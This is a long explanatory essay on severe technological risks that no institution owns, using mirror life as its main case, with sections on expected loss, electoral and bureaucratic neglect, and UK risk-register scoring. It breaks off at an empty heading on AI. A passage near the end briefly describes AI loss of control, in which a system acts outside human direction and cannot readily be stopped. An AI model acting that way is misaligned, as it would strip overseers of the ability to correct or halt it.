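# Rare, severe technological risks that no one is responsible for

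## What it means for a rare technological risk to have an owner

Some technological risks are unlikely to cause harm in any given year but could do enormous damage, and no institution is responsible for managing them. Mirror life is one of the clearer examples. In every known organism, proteins consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA normally twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness throughout, but none exists. Chemists have made mirror versions of single molecules for decades. These show promise as drugs because they last longer in the body and the immune system does not recognise them, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The worry is that a whole organism could have the same properties and also reproduce. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks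 of Mirror Life*, relay the warning that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants.

In December 2024, more than 30 scientists from ten countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create such an organism without compelling evidence that it would be safe. Several of them had been working towards a mirror cell. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the group included recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 to design, build and deploy one.

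The field then stopped voluntarily. The Mint opinion piece *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* credits the halt to five conditions that happened to hold at once: the researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had come in, the community was small, no state had staked its competitive position on the work, and the pioneers were willing to give it up. If one of those conditions lapses, no one enforces the halt. Some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a strategy from the research institute RAND.

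On 28 July 2026 the US government released a policy that prohibits federal funding for seven categories of dangerous pathogen research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, found that a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in the prohibition. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal money and face a five-year bar on new life-science grants. But the policy covers only research that the federal government pays for. Rules for privately funded work would need an act of Congress, and no government had legislated a ban on mirror life by September 2026, as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported. A federal grant officer can now refuse to fund the creation of a mirror bacterium, but it is much less clear who would be responsible for stopping a privately funded laboratory, or one in a country with no such policy.

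### Tail risks and their owners

Mirror life is a tail risk, an event with a low estimated probability that would cause very great harm. The name refers to the tails of a statistical distribution, the thin ends far from the ordinary outcomes.

A risk owner is the person or body with the duty, the authority and the resources to manage a risk. This is slightly stricter than the usual professional definition. Under ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international guideline better known as ISO 31000, top management should "identify individuals who have the accountability and authority to manage risk (risk owners)". ISO's companion vocabulary, reproduced in full in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), widens "individuals" to a "person or entity" but keeps the same two elements. Accountability corresponds to duty. The definition here adds resources because ISO 31000 covers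 money and staff in a separate clause, so a manager can be a risk owner in ISO's sense and have no budget. A risk is unowned if no person or body has all three of duty, authority and resources.

ISO wrote both documents for organisations, assuming a top management that can assign an owner to each risk. A cabinet can play a similar role in a national government, but there is no equivalent for the world as a whole. National borders would not contain a mirror bacterium.

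Owning the thing that creates a risk is different from owning the risk. A laboratory owns its equipment and experiments, but most of the people an escaped organism would infect have no connection to the laboratory. Celeste Young, a researcher at Victoria University in Australia, found a similar split for natural hazards. CoastAdapt's *Who owns my risk?* summarises her results. Many kinds of institutions owned the assets in fairly even shares, but responsibility for consequences and for action lay mostly with local and state government. She also found no clear mechanism for working out how ownership of a risk passes from one body to another as the risk changes in scale or over time. That problem is worse for a technology that moves from a university to a company to a foreign competitor.

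### Three ways for a risk to lack an owner

A risk can lack an owner because no body has a duty to manage it. Privately funded mirror-life research in the United States nearly fits this description, since researchers have described the danger in detail but the new federal rules do not cover it. According to the International Risk Governance Council, organisations divide work into compartments so that each can concentrate on a specific problem, but a new kind of problem can fall outside all of them. The Council's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010) describes the result as risks that nobody considers to be anyone's responsibility. Israel tries to close this gap by requiring ministries to plan for risks that do not fall explicitly within their mandates.

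In other cases, several bodies share responsibility for a risk. A power failure across Switzerland and Italy in September 2003 affected 56 million people. Both countries had competent grid operators with a clear job, but investigators partly blamed misunderstandings between them, including over how they shared responsibility. Shared responsibility can also be unclear within one government. Ireland assigns each risk to a lead department but has no standard procedure for emerging risks that cut across departments. OECD's *Managing Emerging Critical Risks* warns that this can leave no single entity accountable for them.

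A body can also be responsible for a risk but lack the means to manage it. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency was clearly responsible for responding. The agency was short of staff and money, and IRGC links its severely inadequate preparation and response to those shortages. A responsible body can also lack authority. During the British epidemic of BSE, or "mad cow disease", the government banned certain cattle offal from human food, but much of the industry ignored the ban because the government had not provided the measures to enforce it.

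It is worth knowing which of these has happened, because the remedies have little in common. Extra money for the Swiss and Italian grid operators would not have told them who was to do what. The three also differ in how easily an outsider can detect them. Anyone can look up whether a law or policy assigns a duty. Shortages of staff and skill are harder to see from outside, and a formal assignment can hide them for years. They also feed one another. A US official told the OECD's researchers that leaders may be reluctant to accept new responsibilities when no resources come with them, so the fear of becoming an underfunded owner is one reason why some risks have none. (Other causes of neglect, such as short terms of office, work alongside it.)

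A risk without an owner can still be managed. The scientists who gave up mirror life had no formal authority, yet they have probably done more than any government so far to reduce the risk. Having an owner also doesn't guarantee good management. The US policy of July 2026 provides for an independent review board and real penalties, but the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters in an article carried by Huxiu that it could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 under the preceding order concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and they remain suspended. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, transparent criteria for what counts as dangerous. Ownership does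 not ensure safety, but it lets people demand that kind of correction from someone in particular.

### Expected loss

Whether a tail risk deserves an owner depends partly on its size, and the simplest measure of size is expected loss: the probability of the event multiplied by the harm it would do. Take an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year that would kill a million people. The expected loss is

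0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths a year.

On this measure, the event is as serious as a hazard that kills 1,000 people every year. A precaution that cut the event's probability by a tenth would save 100 lives a year in expectation.

The two hazards look nothing alike to the people responsible for them. The steady one produces victims, statistics and complaints every year. The rare one most likely produces nothing during a whole career. If the yearly chance stays constant and the years are independent, the chance of at least one event in 30 years is

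1 − (1 − 0.001)^30 ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. An official who ignored the risk for 30 years would have a 97% chance of never seeing the event.

The yearly chance of disaster probably isn't constant for a new technology. Nobody can release a mirror bacterium until somebody can make one, and the scientists who warned about them in 2024 thought that was at least a decade away. If the chance is zero for ten years and 1 in 1,000 a year for the next twenty, the 30-year risk falls from 3% to 2%. But RAND's strategists argue that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so an owner may have to act during the ten years when there is no risk of release.

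Expected loss is a limited measure of risk. It treats a million deaths at once as equal to a thousand deaths a year for a thousand years, although a society can absorb a thousand deaths a year and might not recover from a million at once. It also can't be calculated without a probability.

### Rare on the record, or without precedent

For some rare events, that probability comes from a record. Very large volcanic eruptions leave sulphur in polar ice, and researchers can count the layers. The National's *Volcanoes are the next big threat humanity is unprepared for* (2022) reports that an eruption ten to a hundred times larger than the 2022 Tonga eruption happens about once every 625 years, an estimate that experts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk drew from sulphur spikes in ancient ice. That is roughly a 15% chance over a century, close to the one-in-six chance that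 the centre's Lara Mani quoted in a University of Birmingham release. Scientists had previously thought such eruptions half as frequent, but a twofold correction leaves the risk in the same general range, and an official can plan around it.

A good estimate of a risk does not make anyone responsible for it. In *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, the volcanologists Cassidy and Mani found no coordinated action or large-scale investment to prepare for such an eruption. Governments do fund defences against asteroid collisions, which Cassidy and Mani consider far less likely.

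Other risks have no record at all. Nobody has ever made a mirror organism, for example, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate or limit the probability of a disaster. Even for technologies that do exist, the absence of past disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a technology has been used for 30 years without a catastrophe, the highest yearly probability p compatible with that history, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves (1 − p)^30 = 0.05, which gives about 1 in 10. Those 30 years alone therefore cannot distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 20 from one of 1 in 10,000.

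Analysts can still reason from mechanism. The scientists' case against mirror life rests largely on existing experiments and established biology, and one can break the disaster into stages: somebody makes the organism, it escapes or somebody releases it, it survives and spreads. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives an overall figure. The trouble is that the errors multiply too. If each of the three estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the product could be out by a factor of 27 in either direction. For an event that would kill a million people, much smaller errors than that already change the picture:

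| Chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Chance of at least one event in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.3% |

Researchers' estimates for eruptions differ by at most a row or two in such a table. For mirror life, nobody can say with confidence which row applies, or whether a million is the right order of magnitude for the deaths. Asimov Press notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the scientists' technical report, and that nobody knows how a mirror organism would spread or when one could exist. In such a case, "low probability" may mean only that nobody has a good estimate. The probability of a sudden jump in AI capability is also hard to estimate, because such a jump would by definition break the trend that forecasters use.

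Standard terminology hides the difference between measured and subjective estimates of risk. ISO's vocabulary defines "frequency" as the number of events per unit of time, but uses "likelihood" for any chance of something happening, whether measured or judged subjectively. Two risks can therefore have the same likelihood score even if one estimate is based on ice cores and the other on a committee's guess.

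### Five steps from warning to action

A risk that a society manages deliberately passes through five steps.

1. Spot: somebody notices that the event could happen and describes it.
2. Score: analysts estimate its likelihood and its harm, and compare it with other risks.
3. Research: investigators work on the uncertainties that matter most to the decision.
4. Assign: a government, or another body with the power to do so, gives someone the duty, the authority and the resources.
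5. Act: the owner makes the event less likely or less harmful, or decides openly to accept the risk.

Most of this follows ISO 31000, where the corresponding terms are risk identification, analysis and evaluation, and treatment. ISO 31000 has no separate research step and provides only for "further enquiry as necessary", which suits a company whose risks are mostly familiar. It also deals with ownership earlier, when an organisation designs its framework, before it assesses particular risks. A society facing a new technology usually discovers a risk first and then has to find an owner for it, which is difficult. The OECD found that governments in Ireland, Israel, Korea and the United States had processes for recognising emerging risks but consistently struggled to turn what they recognised into policy.

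Real cases also skip steps or take them out of order. The researchers who were trying to build mirror life spotted the risk themselves, and their 299-page technical report supplied much of the research. The risk still has no defensible numerical score. Action began before assignment, as scientists abandoned their own projects more than a year before the US government wrote its footnote. The rest of the assignment exists only as proposals. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, suggests that research funders restrict money for high-risk work and that existing or new international bodies codify the norm against creating mirror life. Meanwhile, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", as quoted by BBC Science Focus, and that laboratories had already built several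 of its foundational parts.

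## Why rare and severe risks go unclaimed

Governments and their agencies are the obvious candidates to take responsibility for rare, severe risks because they can pass laws, raise money and plan for decades, but they mostly leave such risks alone. This can happen without anyone being careless, since politicians, administrators and whole countries can each have sensible reasons to wait for someone else to act.

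### Elections

Take a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year, and a politician with a four-year term. The chance that the term passes without the disaster is

0.999^4 ≈ 0.996.

The disaster would occur in about one term of office in 250. A precaution that cut its yearly chance by a tenth would prevent it in roughly one term in 2,500. The reduction in expected loss may well justify the cost, but the politician who paid for the precaution will almost certainly have no result to show voters at the next election.

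This would matter less if voters rewarded the effort itself. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether they do, using county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 and records of federal spending and disaster damage. They compared each county with itself over time, to remove lasting differences between places, and allowed for the national swing at each election. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, but relief spending after disasters won votes. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, and they estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000.

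It did have an effect on damage. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million, while the extra 1% cost $6.7 million:

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar in a single cycle.

Levees and warning systems last longer than four years, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness is worth about $15 in total, assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports a wider split for 1985 to 2010, with 97% going to relief.

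The $15 is an average over projects that the government chose to fund. It probably funded the most urgent ones first, so the next dollar would return less, as Healy and Malhotra acknowledge. They also studied common hazards. In 95% of their observations, the county had suffered at least one event causing $50,000 or more in damage during the previous three years. The figure is very weak evidence of the return on preparing for something that has never happened. The electoral result probably applies better to such events, because voters who give no credit for flood defences in places that flood are unlikely to give it for defences against an unfamiliar organism.

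It is less clear why voters behave this way. Simple short-sightedness doesn't fit the data well. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term won no votes either. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief that went to communities, such as money for clearing debris. Protection against a tail risk can hardly ever take the form of a direct payment to individuals.

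*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't want prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. The survey also described hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Raising prevention spending helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. Voters also approved 82% of the 11 state referendums on disaster prevention held between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% of comparable referendums in general, but with so few prevention referendums, the gap amounts to less than one referendum.

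These results can both be right. Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what each governor had done, but real voters see relief on the news and seldom hear about a strengthened levee. Politicians may also misread the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found the American public equally interested in preparedness and relief, and concluded that legislators were failing to use that support. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short, a co-author of the 2024 paper, told officials who expect no reward for prevention that "you are wrong". His conditions were that the spending not be wasteful, the project be bipartisan, and officials explain what it is for.

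Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that information about past losses could motivate support for preparedness, without difficult predictions about future ones. That is encouraging for flood defence but less so for new technologies, such as mirror bacteria, that have caused no losses yet. *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness* (Hartmann 2023), a study set in rural Malawi, proposes that voters value effective preparedness but doubt that it will work. A government would find it hard to dispel that doubt about a precaution that no event has tested.

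### Agencies

Permanent agencies often avoid new tasks, so they may not take on a tail risk even though civil servants don't stand for election. James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989), a standard study of American government, challenged the common view that agencies always try to expand. Wilson thought they care more about autonomy. According to a reader's review on Goodreads, his examples include J. Edgar Hoover, who kept the FBI out of drug and organised crime cases because he feared that the work would corrupt his agents or blur the bureau's focus, and the US Army, which worked in 1947 to turn its own air arm into a separate service.

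Fear of blame helps explain why agencies are reluctant to take on these risks. Underbelly's *wilson on bureaucracy belated review* (2013) quotes Wilson's observation that police administrators rarely lose their jobs because crime has gone up, but easily lose them if somebody shows that the department abused a citizen or failed to answer a call. A review from FEE, an American free-market foundation, makes the more general point that an agency earns no profit from success, so its staff care more about avoiding mistakes than about results.

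By this reasoning, an agency has little to gain from taking on a tail risk. If nothing happens, auditors will ask what the money bought. If the agency raises a false alarm, it looks foolish, and if the disaster comes, it gets the blame. An agency that never accepted the job avoids all of this. The US official who told the OECD that leaders resist new responsibilities without new resources also cited a broader "lack of incentives" to take responsibility for risks. That is only one interview, but it fits Wilson's account. This reluctance can lessen, however. OECD's *Strengthening national systems for managing emerging critical risks* reports that risk initiatives at the US Department of Homeland Security advanced further when leaders supplied clear direction and resources.

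A risk can go unclaimed because no agency's staff have noticed it. Bach and Wegrich's *Blind Spots, Biased Attention, and the Politics of Non-coordination* argues that agencies overlook problems, and fail to coordinate with one another, because of behaviour that is rational from their own point of view. A London School of Economics summary of their book describes one such bias, selective perception, which the division of tasks within an organisation reinforces. For example, a food regulator looks for contaminated food and a medicines regulator looks for unsafe drugs. A start-up making mirror-image molecules might look unremarkable to both, even if its work brought the creation of a whole mirror organism closer. Telling staff to be more vigilant would do little to help, because they are already attending to what their jobs require. Bach and Wegrich instead consider changes to routine, including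 impact assessments and "joined-up government", in which departments work together on shared problems.

The evidence on agencies is thinner than the evidence on voters, and consists mostly of case histories, which an author can choose to fit an argument. But Recchia and Belfield, two Cambridge researchers on risk, note that national defence establishments often do have the means to make decisions about extreme risks. This exception fits the explanation, because preparing for unlikely attacks is their core task. The same focus on core tasks that leads other agencies to turn such work away leads a defence ministry to protect it.

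### Many hands and shared benefits

Some risks involve many organisations, but none of them is responsible for the risk as a whole. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He called this the problem of many hands. Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and whether they could plead ignorance or compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known or controlled very little, and blaming everyone collectively, because that lets each individual off lightly.

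Thompson was mainly concerned with judging officials for what they had done, but the same difficulty also weakens the incentive to act beforehand. A funder, a university, a chemical supplier and a journal editor might each play a small part in the creation of a mirror organism. Any of them could object, but none could be sure of stopping it, and each could say afterwards that the others had let it through. Thompson's test could divide the blame among them, but it would not establish in advance whose decision it was.

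Countries have another reason to hold back, because protection against a global disaster is a public good. Nobody can exclude others from the benefit, and one person's protection leaves no less for anyone else. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and saves an expected 100 lives a year worldwide. If governments value a saved life at $5 million, the world gains $500 million a year, ten times the cost. A country with 1% of the world's population gains only $5 million, a tenth of the cost, so it should refuse to pay for the precaution alone if it considers only its own interests. A country would need at least a tenth of the world's population to break even, and only India and China are that large.

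Future generations also benefit and pay nothing. Recchia and Belfield think dispersed benefits and immediate costs together tempt governments "to coast and hope others will pick up the slack".

The temptation to let others pay does less damage where one willing payer is enough. For example, one country's telescopes can find a dangerous asteroid for everyone. Mirror life is a harder case, because a ban protects the world only as well as the least careful country enforces it. A country that pays for strict enforcement at home may gain very little safety if the work moves abroad. Competition between AI developers creates a similar difficulty.

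### Judging small probabilities

People also find small probabilities hard to use. In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the name "probability neglect" to one form of this difficulty, in which people with strong feelings about an outcome respond to how bad it is and barely to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18, which are much closer to proportional to the odds.

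On its own, probability neglect would make people worry too much about tail risks, but it leads to inaction when the outcome is too abstract or unfamiliar to provoke any feeling. Public attention therefore depends heavily on recent events. Experts called the flood danger in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. California's voters then approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government invested so heavily in protecting passenger jets that Healy and Malhotra wonder whether it spent too much.

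Public attention also fades. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The drop is very large, though inexact because the two questions differ.

Errors of judgement probably explain when the public worries about a risk better than they explain why no one is responsible for it. In their review of research on these biases, Gilens and colleagues note that the strength of the biases depends heavily on how a choice is framed, and doubt that they produce widespread opposition to prevention. An agency with a permanent duty and budget would keep working when public attention moved elsewhere.

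### The same failures in different cases

IRGC lists 23 common failures in handling risk, 10 in understanding risks and 13 in managing them. Several correspond to the causes above.

| Cause of neglect | Entry in IRGC's list | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Reconciling time horizons | New Orleans levee works begun after a 1965 hurricane, still unfinished in 2005 |
| Agency incentives | Organisational capacity | US emergency agency short of staff and money before Katrina |
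| Many hands | Dispersed responsibilities | Swiss and Italian power failure, 2003 |
| Public goods | Commons problems and externalities | Mirror-life research outside the reach of US funding rules |
| Judgement | Early warning; assessing potential surprises | Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004; attacks of 11 September 2001 |

The cases come from IRGC, except for the levee case, which comes from Healy and Malhotra, and mirror life, which became a public concern long after IRGC drew up its list.

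People have failed to notice or imagine dangers as physically different as tsunamis, HIV and terrorist attacks. The Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system in 2004, although tsunamis had struck there before, and about 230,000 people died. The system that governments installed afterwards gave Indonesia more than 15 minutes' warning of a tsunami in 2007. In the United States, education campaigns about HIV began seven years after the first diagnoses. IRGC notes that before the September 2001 attacks, American experts had some warnings of such an attack but thought of terrorists as hostage-takers who wanted to negotiate.

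Katrina appears twice in the table because elections and a weak agency both contributed to the damage. Such a combination is probably typical of bad outcomes, and it makes it hard to say how much any one cause contributed. IRGC's method can't separate the causes, because IRGC collected cases in which something went wrong. It would have missed cases where dispersed responsibility caused no trouble, so its list can't be used to estimate how often these weaknesses end in disaster.

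### When neglect is reasonable

A sceptic can accept all of this and still think governments are right to ignore most tail risks, partly because most alarms are false. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 possible catastrophes and five are real. A screening process that catches four of the five and wrongly passes 5% of the rest will produce about 54 alarms, of which about 50 are false. An official who dismissed every alarm would be right about 93% of the time. False alarms cost money, and IRGC warns that they also undermine confidence in the warning system.

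But missing a real danger can do far more harm than investigating a false alarm. If it costs $2 million to investigate an alarm, checking all 54 costs $108 million, or $27 million for each real danger found. That is cheap if the danger could kill a million people. Acting on all 54 alarms would be much harder to justify. When IRGC reviewed the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones, the evidence did not indicate long-term effects such as cancer but could not completely rule them out. A government that restricted every technology with similar evidence would have lost mobile phones and many other useful things. The sceptic therefore has a strong case against expensive action on weak evidence, but not against a modest investigation.

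The sceptic also objects that nobody can estimate the probabilities. An event that would kill all eight billion people has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year if its yearly chance is one in a million, and eight if the chance is one in a billion. No record is enough to show which chance is right, so anyone can make a speculative danger look urgent by choosing the larger one. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, since that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men don't worry about it.

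Buffon's rule fails because its answer depends on the period over which the risk is measured. A 1-in-1,000 yearly risk is about 1 in 365,000 on any given day, so a government applying the rule every morning would never act, even though the risk comes to 3% over 30 years. Small risks also add up. Fifty independent dangers, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, give a 22% chance of at least one disaster in 50 years. The complaint about invented numbers is still valid, and it is strongest against dangers for which nobody can describe a mechanism, or say what evidence would show the fear to be mistaken. Mirror life is not one of these dangers, because biologists can examine each stage of the feared disaster.

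Attention is limited too, and this may be the sceptic's best argument. Ministers have few hours to spare, and an agency that took up every danger would do its main job badly. Hoover was reasonable to worry about the FBI's focus. There is also no evidence that preparing for a speculative catastrophe would return anything like the $15 for each dollar spent that Healy and Malhotra estimated for ordinary disasters.

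Even so, being responsible for a risk need not take much attention. For most of the 54 alarms, it might mean one official who reads the evidence once a year and recommends doing nothing. That neglect would be reasonable, because somebody has looked at the risk, can give reasons for doing nothing, and will look again if the evidence changes. The neglect in the cases above was seldom reasonable in this way. Nobody appears to have weighed preparedness against relief and decided to spend one-sixteenth as much on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra don't claim to know the right balance, but they estimate that spending $1 more per person on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion.

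## How national risk registers find and score rare risks

Some governments keep a national risk register, a published list of serious risks, each scored for likelihood and impact. Reviewing the list regularly lets a government consider a danger before it causes a disaster. The UK's register is a useful example because the government explains how it arrives at the scores. The current edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of an internal document, the National Security Risk Assessment, and leaves out some highly sensitive subjects. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, 95 in all. The 2023 edition had 89, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*.

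### From a proposed risk to a score

In Britain, officials from across government collect descriptions of the worst form each national risk might reasonably take, then assess how likely and how harmful it would be. The Royal Academy of Engineering describes this exercise in *Building resilience*, an outside review of the method that the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, commissioned in January 2021. When the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a Cabinet Office unit, ran the exercise, departments agreed on a scenario, received a spreadsheet and guidance from the Secretariat, and filled in the figures.

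Scoring risks from written scenarios suits a risk that is already part of somebody's job. Officials who manage flood defences, for example, can easily describe a bad flood. But a risk that falls between departments may have nobody to write its scenario, so it can be left off the register before anyone has scored it.

Each scenario has to be a "reasonable worst case", which the government defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". The river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", half the population falls ill.

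Officials then estimate the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in a fixed period, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* explains. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for malicious acts such as cyber attacks, because those threats can change much faster. The impact score runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment.

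Panels of experts from industry, local bodies, charities, universities and government then challenge the assessments. The UK government says this protects against groupthink. Finally, each risk goes on a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and impact. Disease X has an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance of happening within five years. A national power failure is also rated catastrophic, but much less likely.

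New analysis can change the scores. In the 2026 edition, the impact score for water infrastructure failure rose to 5 after analysts found that such a failure would disrupt essential services much more than they had expected.

### Where a 1-in-1,000 risk falls

Take again an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year. If it would be an accident, the chance over five years is

1 − 0.999^5 ≈ 0.50%,

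which puts it in the second-lowest likelihood band, 0.2–1%. If someone would have to cause it deliberately, the chance over two years is

1 − 0.999^2 ≈ 0.1999%.

The deliberate event falls just inside the lowest band, which covers everything below 0.2%. Both events are equally likely in any given year.

The same conversion works for all five bands in the 2026 edition, assuming that the yearly chance stays constant:

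| Likelihood score | Chance within the period | Yearly chance, accident or natural hazard (five years) | Yearly chance, malicious act (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1 in 18 | Over 1 in 7 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 | 1 in 40 to 1 in 7 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 to 1 in 40 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200 |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 1 in 2,500 | Under 1 in 1,000 |

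The yearly figures are rounded. At each boundary, a malicious act is about two and a half times as likely per year as an accident with the same score. A planner who compares two risks by their position on the matrix could easily miss this difference.

The short period causes a more serious problem for technologies that do not exist yet. Looking further ahead can change the order of two risks if one of them has not started yet, even though it would not if both had constant yearly chances. In the earlier mirror bacterium example, the yearly chance of disaster was zero for ten years and 1 in 1,000 after that, so its five-year score would be based on a chance of zero. An accident with a steady yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 would have a five-year chance of about 0.25% and score a 2. Over 30 years the order reverses, with a chance of about 2% for the mirror bacterium and 1.5% for the accident. A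 five-year assessment would give nobody a reason to act in the first ten years, when prevention is easiest.

The reliance on one scenario for each risk can hide most of the expected loss. Suppose a laboratory accident has a 1% chance over five years of killing 1,000 people, and a 0.01% chance of killing ten million. The expected losses over the five years are

0.01 × 1,000 = 10 deaths

and

0.0001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 deaths.

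Officials could well choose the smaller accident as the reasonable worst case and exclude the larger one as a highly unlikely extreme. They would then be planning for about 1% of the expected deaths. The register does divide some risks into several scenarios, but it divides flooding, for example, by type (tidal, river and surface-water) rather than by severity.

Risks in the extreme categories can also differ greatly. Each likelihood band between the lowest and the highest covers a fivefold range, but the lowest band has no lower limit. An accident with a yearly chance of 1 in 3,000 and one with a yearly chance of 1 in 3 million both score 1. If each would kill a million people, the expected loss is about 333 deaths a year from the first and about one death every three years from the second. Fifty independent accidents with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 each would also score 1 individually,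 but as a group they would score 3, because the chance of at least one within five years is about 2.5%.

The top level of the impact scale, 5, has no upper limit. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought the 2023 edition understated the danger from pandemics because its assumptions, including a fatality rate of 2.5%, still seemed to be based on influenza. If half of the UK's roughly 69 million people fell ill, that rate would mean about 860,000 deaths. A pathogen that killed 25% of those it made ill would cause ten times as many deaths but would also score 5.

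The government has a reasonable answer to some of this. It uses the register to prepare for emergencies, and planning for the most extreme version of every risk would cost far too much. It also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. A working generator helps a hospital through a power cut whether the cause is a storm, a cyber attack or something nobody listed. Leaving a rare risk off the register therefore does less harm to emergency response. But these preparations do little to prevent a risk such as a laboratory making a mirror bacterium, because prevention depends on the cause.

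Using a wider range of scenarios would solve part of the problem without requiring better probability estimates. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends building scenarios to explore uncertainty. Officials could keep the reasonable worst case for planning stockpiles and add a more extreme scenario to see whether a precaution might prevent it. This would create more work for departments and probably lead to arguments about which extreme scenarios deserve the effort.

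### Acute and chronic risks

The matrix covers acute risks, which are discrete emergencies such as a fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. The UK government uses a separate method to assess chronic risks, which are problems that build up over a long time. In July 2025 it published the *Chronic risks analysis*, its first assessment made specifically for medium- and long-term risks. The analysis lists 26 risks under seven themes, which include technology, biosecurity and the environment. The government classes climate change, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and artificial intelligence (AI) as chronic risks.

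The register separates chronic risks from acute ones for a practical reason. A slow decline in the effectiveness of antibiotics has no single date when an emergency team could respond, and a five-year chance of it "happening" would mean very little. The two kinds of risk also affect each other. Whenever the government updates the register, the people responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks such as AI could make it worse. For instance, AI can automate cyber attacks and let less skilled people carry them out.

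AI is hard to classify because it can cause both chronic and acute harm. Its effects on work or public debate may build up over years, but an AI system could also cause an emergency within hours. The most serious acute risk from AI is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. In 2023, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience complained that the register's acute risks did not include AI, although the government had acknowledged that AI risks could be either chronic or acute.

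Climate change is classified as a chronic risk, but heatwaves and floods, which it makes worse, have their own places on the matrix. The government could treat AI the same way, keeping its gradual effects in the chronic analysis and giving a sudden loss of control its own scenario and score.

### AI in the 2025 and 2026 editions

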